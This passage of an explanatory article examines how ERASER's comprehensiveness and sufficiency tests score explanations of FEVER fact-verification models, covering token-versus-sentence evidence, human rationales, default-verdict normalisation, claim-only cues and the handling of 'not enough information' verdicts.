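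The other result comes from a system that Tao Lei and colleagues designed in 2016, in which the selector can choose any tokens. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version with human-marked evidence and another with only the correct verdicts. The second version's selector chose almost nothing that annotators had marked (a token F1 of 0.000), yet its verdict F1 was 0.718, almost identical to the first version's 0.719. Patterns in the claims are a likely explanation.

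### Sentences as evidence, tokens as the test

FEVER's annotators marked sentences, but ERASER's attribution methods rank individual tokens. This mismatch affects all three columns of scores.

At the 10% length, the test erases about 33 tokens from an average article, roughly enough for one evidence sentence. An attribution method will usually select tokens scattered across the article. For the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, it might choose "married" and "four" from the decisive sentence and 31 other words from elsewhere. Deleting them reduces that sentence to "Crawford times", which no longer supports the claim, so comprehensiveness may be high. Keeping only those words gives the verifier a string of fragments, and a low probability could mean either that the rationale lacks evidence or that the verifier cannot interpret the fragments. Neither procedure directly tests the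 full sentence that a fact-checking tool would show its user.

The 50% length covers about 163 tokens and the human evidence only about 65, so even a perfect ranking must include about 100 tokens that annotators did not mark. At this length, the two tests are also the same for a random ranking, because deleting a random half of the words leaves the same kind of text as keeping a random half. The four words "Crawford married four times" would all survive about one time in sixteen, compared with about two times in three when the test deletes a random 10%.

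Despite this damage, the verifier's confidence did not fall much. Random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.034, which implies that the average drops at the five lengths add up to about 0.20. Unless some of these drops were negative, deleting a random half of the article lowered the verdict's probability by at most 0.20 on average. Deleting that much would have broken most short phrases, so the verifier must have worked well with fragments or relied on something other than the article's exact statements.

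Shorter highlights solve only part of the problem. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the top 1% to 5% of tokens for long texts, partly to avoid inputs with too few words left. This keeps the text largely intact in the deletion test, but in the sufficiency test the model receives at most 5% of the text, which would be about 16 tokens of an average FEVER article.

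The mismatch also lowers the agreement scores. AUPRC treats every token of a marked sentence as evidence, including "the" and the full stop. A method that correctly ranked "married" and "four" first would score lower if it ranked the sentence's other words low. This may partly explain why even LIME's AUPRC was not far above random.

One remedy is to erase larger units that make sense by themselves. Atanasova and colleagues did this with sentences on ERASER's FEVER data. During training, they rewarded their system when the selected sentences alone preserved its verdict and when the remaining sentences alone did not. The verdict F1 rose only from 89.3% to 89.5%, and the proportion of claims with both a correct verdict and complete evidence fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. They suggest that FEVER claims often have several possible explanations, which makes it unclear which sentence should count as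 a complete explanation.

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) studied phrases, a compromise between sentences and tokens. They asked annotators to match phrases in FEVER claims with phrases in the evidence, then tested the phrases on six BERT-type models and divided the scores by the number of tokens erased. The shortest meaningful phrases, mostly single words, had higher comprehensiveness than random phrases, but longer ones mostly did not. They think the longer phrases contained too many irrelevant words. If so, a whole sentence would score even worse per token, however useful it is to a reader.

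### Later results

The finding that attention does no better than random does not hold in general. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested the language models BERT and BART on FEVER. They compared token highlights from attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values. A Shapley value estimates a token's average effect when it is added to different combinations of other tokens. All three methods beat random highlights on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and attention gave the most comprehensive highlights for BERT.

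Several differences could explain the contrast with ERASER. Sun and colleagues replaced tokens with a mask symbol and counted how often the verdict changed, rather than measuring how far its probability fell. They also took attention from the most important part of the model's last layer, while DeYoung and colleagues used a separate attention layer on top of an LSTM. The poor result in ERASER is therefore best read as applying to one verifier and one kind of attention weight.

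The low agreement with human evidence recurred. Measured against the tokens in human-marked phrases, the three methods scored 56.9% to 61.1% for BERT, below the 63.1% for random tokens, and 52.2% to 59.4% for BART, below the 60.9% for random tokens. On FEVER, highlights can therefore beat random tokens on the erasure tests while matching human evidence less closely than random tokens do.

ERASER's version of FEVER largely excludes claims that require several pieces of evidence, but Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022) applied sufficiency to such claims in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*. They used FEVEROUS, a dataset with evidence in both sentences and table cells, and trained their system so that the verdict from the selected evidence matched the verdict from all 20 pieces supplied with each claim. Like DeYoung and colleagues, they removed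 the NEI claims because these have no marked evidence.

*Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (2023) reports the fidelity of a similar system called CURE. Fidelity is the distance between the model's raw outputs on the full input and on the rationale alone. Lower is better, as with sufficiency, but the values are not comparable with ERASER's because raw outputs are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. HoVer's claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the other two datasets contain political claims.

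| Method | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.229 | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.589 | 0.658 |
| LIME | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 2.613 | 1.640 | 2.266 |

LIME does worse than integrated gradients on all three datasets, so its success in ERASER does not carry over to every verifier and measure. CURE's lead is even less surprising than LIME's was on FEVER, because CURE's training minimises fidelity, among other quantities. On HoVer, CURE also had the advantage of longer rationales, keeping about 70% of the tokens in the evidence sentences, while LIME kept about 10%. Length cannot fully explain the results, though, because SHAP kept 74% and did worst.

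Recent work with large language models tends to use whole sentences and measure accuracy instead of probability, as in the deletion tests by Deng and colleagues.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) uses 200 of ERASER's FEVER articles to study how well a shortened text can replace the original. When the language model gpt-6-luna selected sentences for a particular claim, 25% of the text was enough for 92% accuracy on that claim, the same as with the full article. With a random 25%, accuracy was 56%. This works much like a sufficiency test, but on readable sentences.

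## How does human-marked evidence score, and how much comes from the model's default verdict?

ERASER used human-marked evidence to judge machine highlights but did not report how that evidence scores on the erasure tests. Carton and colleagues ran the tests on human-marked evidence and found that it often scores badly. Sometimes the annotators had left something out, and sometimes the model had not learned to use what they marked. In other cases, the model would have given much the same verdict to a blank input.

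They used six datasets. Three involve labeling a single text: personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (WikiAttack), sentiment in one-sentence review snippets (SST) and sentiment in whole movie reviews. The other three involve comparing two texts: FEVER, e-SNLI and MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On each dataset they trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every word; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with better training. A FEVER rationale in this study is one continuous passage of the article plus the claim, on average about 54 words out of 321.

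With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, human rationales had an average comprehensiveness between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset. Comprehensiveness was far lower with the two simpler models, logistic regression and the random forest. But on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler models. The simpler models' lower initial confidence is a more likely explanation than the same evidence getting worse as the model improves. On SST, logistic regression often gave its label a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, which cannot fall far when words are removed.

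Four of their examples show how differently a low score can arise. Sufficiency is on ERASER's scale, where lower is better.

| Text | What the annotator marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | The release date, but not the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
| Wikipedia comment with two insults | One of the insults | 0.000 | 0.001 |
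| A man sits on a couch; claim that he is lying down | The contrast between sitting and lying | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Friendly Wikipedia comment | Nothing, because there is no attack | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The comment with two insults contains duplicate evidence. In the example of the man on the couch, the annotator marked enough evidence for any human reader, but the model had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. For the friendly comment, the model's default label was "no attack", so even an empty rationale gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score.

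The *No Way Out* result is stranger than the missing title alone would suggest. The probability of the original verdict fell by 0.995, so it must have started at 0.995 or higher and ended at 0.005 or lower. Since there are only two labels, the model must have switched to the opposite verdict with near certainty. But deleting the rationale lowered the probability by only 0.224, to about 0.77. By Carton and colleagues' definition, that deletion also removes the claim, so the model was still fairly confident even though it could not have compared the claim with the evidence.

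### Is FEVER's evidence complete?

DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER among the datasets where annotators marked more or less all the supporting evidence, but Carton and colleagues do not expect its marked passages to cover everything relevant.

The meaning of a low comprehensiveness score depends on whether we treat the human-marked evidence as complete. If it is complete, deleting it leaves the article with no grounds for the verdict, so a model that stays confident must be relying on something else. If it is incomplete, the model may be using another sentence that supports the verdict. In that case, a machine highlight outside the marked text may also be valid evidence that the annotators did not mark, whereas it would be an error if the marked evidence were complete.

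Annotators can lower comprehensiveness by missing alternative evidence, such as a second sentence that proves the claim by itself. They can also worsen sufficiency by missing part of the proof, such as the name that "it" refers to.

FEVER has both problems. The best measure of missing alternatives is an expert search, which found that the regular annotators had marked only about 72% of the evidence. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for ERASER, because the experts searched all of Wikipedia and ERASER's verifier reads a single article. The two groups of researchers may also be describing slightly different evidence. ERASER's training data has 146,856 marked passages for 97,957 claims, or about 1.5 per claim, whereas Carton and colleagues describe each rationale as one passage. If a claim has two marked passages that each prove it, deleting only one should change little.

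Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of their own examples and found about 91% correct. Most of the faulty ones had the right label, but the selected evidence was not enough to establish it. They also let annotators use the page title to work out what a pronoun referred to, without recording when they did so. That probably explains why the *No Way Out* rationale lacked the title. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by putting the page title before every evidence sentence.

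Adding text that the human rationale omits does not always correct the verdict. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) describe a FEVER claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The article mentions a deal to make films with Warner Bros. and later describes Legendary as a subsidiary of the Wanda Group. The human rationale omits the Wanda sentence, and the model wrongly returned "supported". A better system included that sentence in its rationale and still returned "supported".

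Marked evidence can contain too much as well as too little. Atanasova and her co-authors removed sentences from the marked evidence for FEVER claims and asked people whether the rest was still enough. People judged it enough in 166 of 600 cases, because the removed sentence was irrelevant (113 cases) or because the rest repeated its content (53). The 600 cases were divided equally among those where three models agreed that the remaining evidence was enough, those where they agreed that it was not, and those where they disagreed, so these proportions don't carry over to FEVER as a whole.

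Carton and colleagues' fidelity curves track comprehensiveness and sufficiency as random tokens are removed from the rationale, so they should show whether FEVER's rationales are padded or concise. However, the paper supports three different readings of the FEVER curves. Under its key for interpreting the curves, FEVER's rationales are concise. In the discussion, Carton and colleagues instead attribute the curves to irrelevant tokens, then later group FEVER with the datasets whose tokens depend on each other. Dependence doesn't fit the key, under which it should make comprehensiveness worsen slowly, because comprehensiveness worsened quickly on FEVER. Irrelevance conflicts with the discussion itself, where they also take the fast change in sufficiency to mean that there are few irrelevant tokens. "Irrelevance" therefore looks like a slip, and brevity is the only reading that fits the curves.

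Later experiments by Carton, Kanoria and Tan provide some support for brevity. On MultiRC, a model that read only the human rationale stayed more accurate than one that read the full text until about 40% of the rationale's tokens were removed. On FEVER, removing less than 10% eliminated any advantage. This is weak evidence, because FEVER's full rationales gave hardly any advantage.

The FEVER curves are also hard to interpret because the rationale includes the claim. FEVER claims average 9.4 tokens, so roughly one in six of the randomly removed tokens should come from the claim. Sufficiency could therefore change quickly because the claim has become unreadable. Comprehensiveness could worsen quickly because words from the claim, rather than the evidence, are returning to the leftover text.

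### Measuring the default verdict

For FEVER, Carton and colleagues found that deleting human rationales lowered the probability of "refuted" verdicts more than that of "supported" ones. The rationales for the two verdicts were of similar length, so length cannot explain the difference. Carton and colleagues offer two explanations. Refuting evidence may be harder to replace, since an article might support a claim in several places but contradict it in only one. Or the model may tend to predict "supported" when it has little evidence, in which case deletion would barely change the probability of a "supported" verdict.

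A model trained on FEVER is likely to lean towards "supported". The original training set has 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, so about 73% of the training examples are "supported" when only these two labels are used.

To separate the explanations, Carton and colleagues measured the model's probability for its original verdict on an empty input, m(∅)ⱼ. They call the fall from the full input to the empty one the null difference:

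null difference = m(x)ⱼ − m(∅)ⱼ

The drop in the probability of the model's original verdict when the whole input is removed is both the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains the whole input and the sufficiency, on ERASER's scale, of an empty rationale. Both scores can be compared with this drop, because a rationale should not normally matter more than the entire input or be less informative than a blank one.

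For comprehensiveness, they divide by the null difference:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Their formula for sufficiency looks more complicated because they reverse the scale. Write s for ERASER's sufficiency and N for the null difference. Their sufficiency is 1 − s for the rationale and 1 − N for the blank input, and they rescale so that the blank gets 0 and a perfect rationale gets 1:

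[(1 − s) − (1 − N)] / [1 − (1 − N)] = (N − s) / N = 1 − s/N

Reversing the scale again gives s/N, so on ERASER's scale both scores are divided by N. Carton and colleagues also limit the results to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a verifier given an empty input assigns a probability of 0.70 to "supported" and 0.30 to "refuted". The table shows one claim of each kind. All the numbers are invented.

| | Supported claim | Refuted claim |
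|---|---|---|
| Original verdict, full input | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same verdict, empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Same verdict, rationale deleted | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Same verdict, rationale only | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Null difference | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before normalisation, the refuted claim's rationale seems more than twice as comprehensive as the supported claim's, but less sufficient. Both differences come from the model's default verdict. For both claims, deleting the rationale moves the probability 60% of the way from its original value to its value on a blank input.

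On the real FEVER data, normalisation made comprehensiveness similar for the two verdicts, and Carton and colleagues conclude that the original gap came from the model's bias. This is reasonable, because refuting evidence should have kept its higher score if it were truly harder to replace. Normalisation did not remove the gap between labels for movie reviews and MultiRC. It did remove most of the apparent advantage of weak models on sufficiency. It also showed that the empty or nearly empty rationales for friendly Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than a blank input.

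Normalised comprehensiveness is divided by the null difference, the gap between the verdict's probability on the full input and on a blank one, so a small gap can inflate the score. If the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.70, a fall of only 0.01 gives a score of 0.5. Carton and colleagues found that logistic regression seemed to have very comprehensive rationales on SST for this reason. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is undefined. Anyone reporting normalised scores should therefore include the null difference.

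### Scores that move while accuracy does not

Both tests measure a trained model, and the result can depend on when training stopped. Carton and colleagues recalculated the normalised scores for RoBERTa after each of five epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy levelled off after one epoch, but the scores kept changing, and sufficiency on FEVER was one of the clearest cases. The epoch with the best erasure scores was not always the one with the best accuracy. Most of the changes were modest, but they could still change which of two closely matched models or methods scored higher. For example, ERASER's gap of 0.003 between attention and random highlighting comes from a single trained verifier, and stopping at another epoch might well have reversed it.

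A change in probability also doesn't show whether the model can still classify texts correctly. Carton and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on human rationales, and trained and tested on rationales. At least one of the rationale conditions beat full texts on four of the six datasets, although they had expected full texts to give the highest accuracy on all six.

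On MultiRC, human rationales had an average sufficiency of 0.15, which looks like a loss, but accuracy rose when the model read only the rationales. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. The two measures can move in opposite directions because sufficiency is scored against the model's original verdict, even if that verdict was wrong. If the model is wrong on the full text but right on the rationale, accuracy improves and sufficiency gets worse. Such a highlight is useful to a fact-checking team that wants correct verdicts, but it doesn't explain why the model went wrong on the full text.

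FEVER's rationales did well by this standard. Carton, Kanoria and Tan report that BERT's accuracy was 90.2% on full inputs and 89.4% on only the human rationale and the claim. Training on shortened inputs as well gave a small improvement, but a model trained this way can learn to guess the label from which words annotators selected. They suspect this happened on e-SNLI, where accuracy came close to 100%.

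So the marked evidence is usually enough for a correct verdict on FEVER. These results don't show whether the model needed it, because the claim was present in all of these conditions.

### When the claim alone decides the verdict

Schuster and colleagues looked for the phrases in FEVER's claims that give the label away. They ranked each phrase w for each label l by a quantity called local mutual information:

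LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) / p(l)]

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor before it keeps very rare phrases from dominating the list. For "refuted", nearly all the top phrases are negations. Refuted claims make up about 20% of the training set, but they account for 90% of the occurrences of "yet to", 88% of "failed to" and 87% of "refused to". The same phrases predict the same label in the development set, often more strongly, so learning them raises a model's score there.

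The cues come from the way people wrote the claims. Thorne and colleagues noticed in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a sentence without adding "not". They redesigned the interface to highlight claims that contained the word, but this evidently did not solve the problem. General knowledge seems to play a smaller part. When Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model, replacing its pre-trained word representations with random ones lowered accuracy only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

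One of their examples is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won one in July 2019. A verifier that responds to "failed to" would return "refuted" both before and after her victory, so its correct verdict afterwards would not come from reading about the match.

If a verifier responds only to the claim, as in the Magic Johnson case, and the claim stays in place, every rationale scores zero on both tests. Human evidence, LIME's highlights and random words all appear perfectly sufficient and not at all comprehensive.

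Partial reliance on the claim narrows the range of both scores in the same way. Suppose the probability of "refuted" is 0.95 given the claim and the whole article, and 0.85 given the claim alone. Deleting the article lowers the probability by 0.10, so no rationale can have a comprehensiveness above 0.10 unless the remaining text counts against the verdict. Sufficiency can't be worse than 0.10 unless the rationale itself counts against the verdict. In this case, a sufficiency of 0.05 would mean that the rationale recovered only half of what the article contributed, even though the score would look excellent in a results table.

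To test how much verifiers depend on such cues, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that contradicts the original facts but has the same label. For example, one original pair has the claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens and a sentence about his years at Plato's Academy. The new pair has the claim that Aristotle did not visit Athens and an invented sentence in which he never goes there. Swapping the evidence between the two claims changes both labels from "supported" to "refuted". Every claim therefore appears once with each label, so a system that reads only claims gets exactly half of the labels right. The 239 original pairs produced a test set of 956 pairs.

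BERT's drop to 58.3% on the new pairs was typical. NSMN, then the leading FEVER system, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and ESIM, an older network, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%. DeYoung and colleagues put the articles behind the symmetric set in ERASER's validation set, so a researcher could run the erasure tests on these pairs without having trained on their articles. A verifier that relies on the claim would still show low comprehensiveness on these pairs, including the half it gets right.

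Several training methods reduce a model's reliance on cues. Schuster and colleagues (2019) gave more weight to training claims that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a second model that reads only the claim. During training, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the main model gains little from examples that the claim-only model already gets right and has to learn from the rest. The paper reports a gain of 9.8 points on the symmetric set. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only model with a small, weak one that reads both the claim and the evidence, so researchers don't need to know in advance where the cues are.

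| Training method for BERT | Ordinary FEVER, before and after | Symmetric set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted examples | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Claim-only second model | 86.0% → 84.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Weak second model | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |

All three methods lose some accuracy on ordinary FEVER, as expected if part of that accuracy came from cues. The best result on the symmetric set is only about 16 points above guessing.

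Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained BERT further on about 700 symmetric examples. Accuracy on other symmetric examples rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but accuracy on ordinary FEVER, with all three labels, fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. Penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original task limited this drop, with accuracy of 82.2% on ordinary FEVER and 85.1% on the symmetric examples.

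These figures all measure accuracy. If the methods work as intended, comprehensiveness should also rise, because deleting the evidence would leave the verifier with less information. Measuring whether it does would be a useful check on the erasure tests themselves.

### Should the blank input keep the claim?

An "empty input" can mean a claim without evidence, or no text at all. Carton and colleagues used an input containing only the special markers that show where texts begin and end, so their null difference measures the effect of removing the claim and the article together. This is consistent with counting the claim as part of the rationale, but it makes their FEVER scores hard to interpret as scores for evidence.

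Take a verifier that has learned to associate "did not" with "refuted" but also makes some use of the evidence. The (invented) probabilities of "refuted" for the Magic Johnson claim might be:

| Input | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| Claim and full article | 0.97 |
| Claim and article without the rationale | 0.91 |
| Claim only | 0.90 |
| Article without the rationale, no claim | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0.30 |

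If the claim counts as part of the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57 and the null difference is 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. The normalised score is 0.85, which suggests the highlighted evidence was crucial. If the claim stays in every run, comprehensiveness is only 0.97 − 0.91 = 0.06 and the null difference is 0.07.

Normalising gives 0.06 / 0.07 = 0.86, almost the same as before, so it does not reveal the problem. The rationale does account for most of what the evidence contributed, but the evidence contributed very little, and only the null difference with the claim kept in shows that.

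The two baselines work best together because they split the total null difference of 0.67 into 0.60 from adding the claim to a blank input and 0.07 from then adding the article. The claim is added first because a verifier that compares the two texts gains little from the claim alone, so nearly all of its difference comes from adding the article.

The missing claim also complicates Carton and colleagues' finding about the two verdicts. The common cues in FEVER's claims point to "refuted", while the imbalance in its training data favours "supported". When a deletion removes both the claim and the evidence, the model loses the cue for "refuted" as well as the evidence for it, and can fall back on its default of "supported". That alone could make "refuted" verdicts more sensitive to deletion. If the claim had stayed in place, the cue would have remained, and the gap between the verdicts might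 have been smaller or even reversed. Normalising by a completely blank input cannot separate these effects.

The claim should therefore stay in every run used to judge highlighted evidence, including the one with the evidence blanked out. A completely blank input contains no claim to verify, though it is still useful for finding the model's default label. Researchers who publish normalised scores should state which baseline they used and report the verdict's probability given the claim alone, because the normalised score by itself doesn't show how much the evidence mattered.

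## What verdict should follow when the evidence is deleted?

If an article no longer contains the evidence for a claim, the right verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). Comprehensiveness measures only how much probability the original verdict loses, so a verifier that switches from "supported" to "refuted" can score as well as one that switches to NEI.

The case for NEI comes from what the labels mean. A FEVER verdict describes what a body of evidence shows about a claim, not whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to set aside their own knowledge and ask whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. Both "supported" and "refuted" therefore need evidence. If we delete the only sentence about Joan Crawford's marriages from an article, the claim that she has had four loses its support, but the rest of the article does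 not contradict it.

When the evidence for the Crawford claim is deleted from a verifier's input, the verdict should be NEI. The verifier has only its input to go on, and Thorne and colleagues require it to return NEI when the evidence it receives is irrelevant or uninformative. This holds even though one could argue that the claim is still supported, since FEVER's annotators judged claims against all of Wikipedia, which the deletion doesn't change. NEI is not the right verdict if the remaining text still proves the claim, or for the few claims that need no evidence at all. Among 961 errors by their own system, Thorne and colleagues found 11 claims that were either tautologies or self-contradictory.

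### Two labels leave no correct answer

The FEVER verifier that DeYoung and colleagues tested has no NEI label, so it must label every claim "supported" or "refuted", even when it has no evidence. Suppose it gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 for one claim, and the rationale contains everything in the article that bears on that claim. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible results of deleting the rationale.

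| "Supported" after deletion | "Refuted" after deletion | Comprehensiveness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Verdict unchanged |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | No preference |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Opposite verdict |

An uninformed verifier should have no preference between the two verdicts, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45. To score 0.90, it must become as confident in "refuted" as it was in "supported", although the article contains no evidence either way. More generally, if the original probability is c, a two-label verifier can score above c − 0.5 only by switching to the opposite verdict, so switching scores higher than having no preference.

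The switch is still good evidence that the verdict depended on the deleted words. A high score can therefore mean that the highlight is faithful but the verifier mishandles articles without evidence.

After the evidence is deleted, a verifier could reasonably give either verdict a probability of 0.5. It could also reasonably use the share of supported claims in its training data, about 73%, as the probability of "supported". In that second case, if the original verdict had a probability of 0.95, comprehensiveness would be 0.22 for "supported" and 0.68 for "refuted", even if both rationales contained all the evidence.

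Average comprehensiveness can be the same for these different responses. It is 0.45 for a verifier whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.50 on every claim. It is also 0.45 for a verifier whose score stays at 0.95 on half the claims and falls from 0.95 to 0.05 on the other half, although this second verifier never gives an uncertain score when the evidence is deleted.

The large fall can be correct with a different pair of labels, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing what the labels mean. The multi-article dataset HoVer combines refuted and not-enough-information (NEI) claims under the label "not supported". When the evidence for a supported HoVer claim is deleted, "not supported" is the right verdict, and a good verifier should produce a comprehensiveness of 0.90.

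### Three labels and one missing number

Adding NEI gives the verifier a correct answer, but the formula still tracks only the original verdict. Suppose a three-label verifier starts with 0.95 for "supported", 0.02 for "refuted" and 0.03 for NEI. All three of these invented results give a comprehensiveness of 0.90:

| Result of deletion | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Rise in "refuted" | Rise in NEI |
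|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to NEI | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Moves to "refuted" | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Splits between them | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Since the three probabilities always add up to one, whatever "supported" loses must go to the other two labels:

comprehensiveness = rise in NEI + rise in the opposite verdict

Researchers could report these two parts separately without running the verifier again. The total would still measure dependence on the rationale, and the split would show whether the verifier detected that its evidence was missing. The same applies to sufficiency, where a verifier given only a rationale that leaves out half of the proof should shift its confidence to NEI.

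Claims that the verifier labels NEI (not enough information) from the start should be scored separately. A correct NEI verdict means that the article doesn't settle the claim, and deleting part of the article should not change that. Comprehensiveness should therefore be close to zero, which would normally count as a failure. Averaging these scores with those for supported and refuted claims would lower the overall score of a verifier that behaves correctly.

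Deleting evidence can switch a verifier to the opposite verdict. *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, which documents test cases that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2022, includes the claim that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The evidence, "The album was originally released on 2 April 1990 by Columbia Records", refutes it. Without "by Columbia Records", the sentence no longer identifies the record company, and human annotators judged the evidence insufficient. But a BERT verifier that had correctly returned "refuted" for the full sentence returned "supported" for the shortened one. Comprehensiveness measures only the drop in the verifier's confidence in "refuted", so it would count this result as a success for the highlight.

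One likely cause is word overlap. The shortened sentence repeats much of the claim's wording and no longer contains the conflicting name. In FEVER, evidence shares more words with supported claims than with refuted or NEI claims, so a verifier can learn to treat overlap as support.

### Do verifiers notice missing evidence?

The *Unison* example comes from a study by Atanasova and colleagues, which tested whether verifiers recognise that evidence is incomplete. They deleted whole sentences and also optional parts of sentences: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and words that modify nouns or verbs, including adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates. They used software to identify the parts of speech and the structure of each sentence. They aimed to keep the remaining text grammatical and to avoid switching it from supporting a claim to refuting it, or the reverse.

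For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Deleting "heavily" from the evidence leaves a fluent sentence that no longer shows how much he revised it. Such deletions avoid the fragments that ERASER's token deletions often produce, but they can test only text that can be removed grammatically.

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. VitaminC uses edits to Wikipedia to create claims whose verdict depends on small factual changes in the evidence. The researchers kept only cases where all three models were right before the deletion, and three crowdworkers judged each case without using outside knowledge. In the resulting dataset, SufficientFacts, agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two people,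 compared with 0.68 for FEVER's original labels.

| Models' view of the remaining evidence | Cases | People judged it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: enough | 1,000 | 430 |
| Models disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three: not enough | 1,000 | 972 |

The models erred mostly by giving a verdict without enough evidence. When all three returned NEI, people nearly always agreed, but when all three still gave a verdict, people often found that necessary evidence was missing. It does not follow from the 430 cases that the models miss 43% of harmful deletions, because the three groups were chosen to be the same size.

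When all three models accepted the remaining evidence as sufficient, they were wrong more often after the deletion of a whole sentence than after the deletion of a phrase. On FEVER, people judged the evidence insufficient in 119 of the 200 accepted sentence deletions and in 51 of the 200 accepted phrase deletions. On HoVer, the figures were 156 and 55. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to combine facts from several sentences. Marked evidence sentences are also more likely than optional phrases to be necessary, so a model that ignores a deletion is more likely to be wrong when a whole sentence is missing.

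The type of phrase deleted also mattered. When a deletion made the evidence insufficient, the models recognised this for only 21% of adverbial modifiers, compared with 63% of dates. These percentages describe the selected cases in SufficientFacts, not every possible deletion in FEVER.

The low figure for adverbs points to a fault in the verifier rather than in the test. If deleting "heavily" leaves the probability of "supported" unchanged, the word's comprehensiveness is zero, which is accurate because the verifier's verdict did not depend on it. A person would need the word to justify the verdict, so a highlight containing it would be plausible but unfaithful.

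A verifier that returns "not enough information" (NEI) more often is not necessarily better at judging whether evidence is sufficient. ALBERT was the best of the three models at detecting insufficient evidence but the worst at identifying when the remaining evidence was still enough, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Replacing BERT with a verifier that returns NEI more often could therefore raise comprehensiveness, even for rationales that contain nothing important.

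Claim-only cues explain some of the failures. When BERT was given the SufficientFacts claims without any evidence, it returned a verdict other than NEI for 36% of the HoVer claims. For FEVER and VitaminC, the figure was below 4% for every model. The FEVER models therefore usually returned NEI when there was no evidence, but often failed to do so when only part of a passage was deleted.

The models also did fairly well with the wrong evidence. Atanasova and colleagues replaced each FEVER claim's evidence with the passage from another claim that had the most words in common with it, and the models returned NEI for 82% to 85% of claims. The percentages for blank, wrong and incomplete evidence come from different sets of cases, so they can't be compared directly. But they suggest that a verifier can do well when the evidence it needs is obviously absent and still overlook one missing fact.

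### Training on deletions

To improve the models, Atanasova and colleagues created training examples by deleting text from the marked evidence. They labeled a shortened passage NEI only when the two models not being trained both predicted NEI. They also added an irrelevant but similar sentence to some complete evidence without changing its label, and used that sentence alone as another NEI example. The model therefore had to learn that complete evidence remains sufficient when irrelevant text is added, and that shared words alone are not sufficient evidence.

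One version of the method added these examples to the ordinary training data. The table gives its F1 scores on FEVER, out of 100, averaged over the labels and three training runs.

| Model | SufficientFacts, before and after | Ordinary FEVER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.5 → 67.2 | 87.2 → 87.9 |
| RoBERTa | 59.1 → 69.6 | 88.7 → 89.2 |
| ALBERT | 63.0 → 68.6 | 86.7 → 87.3 |

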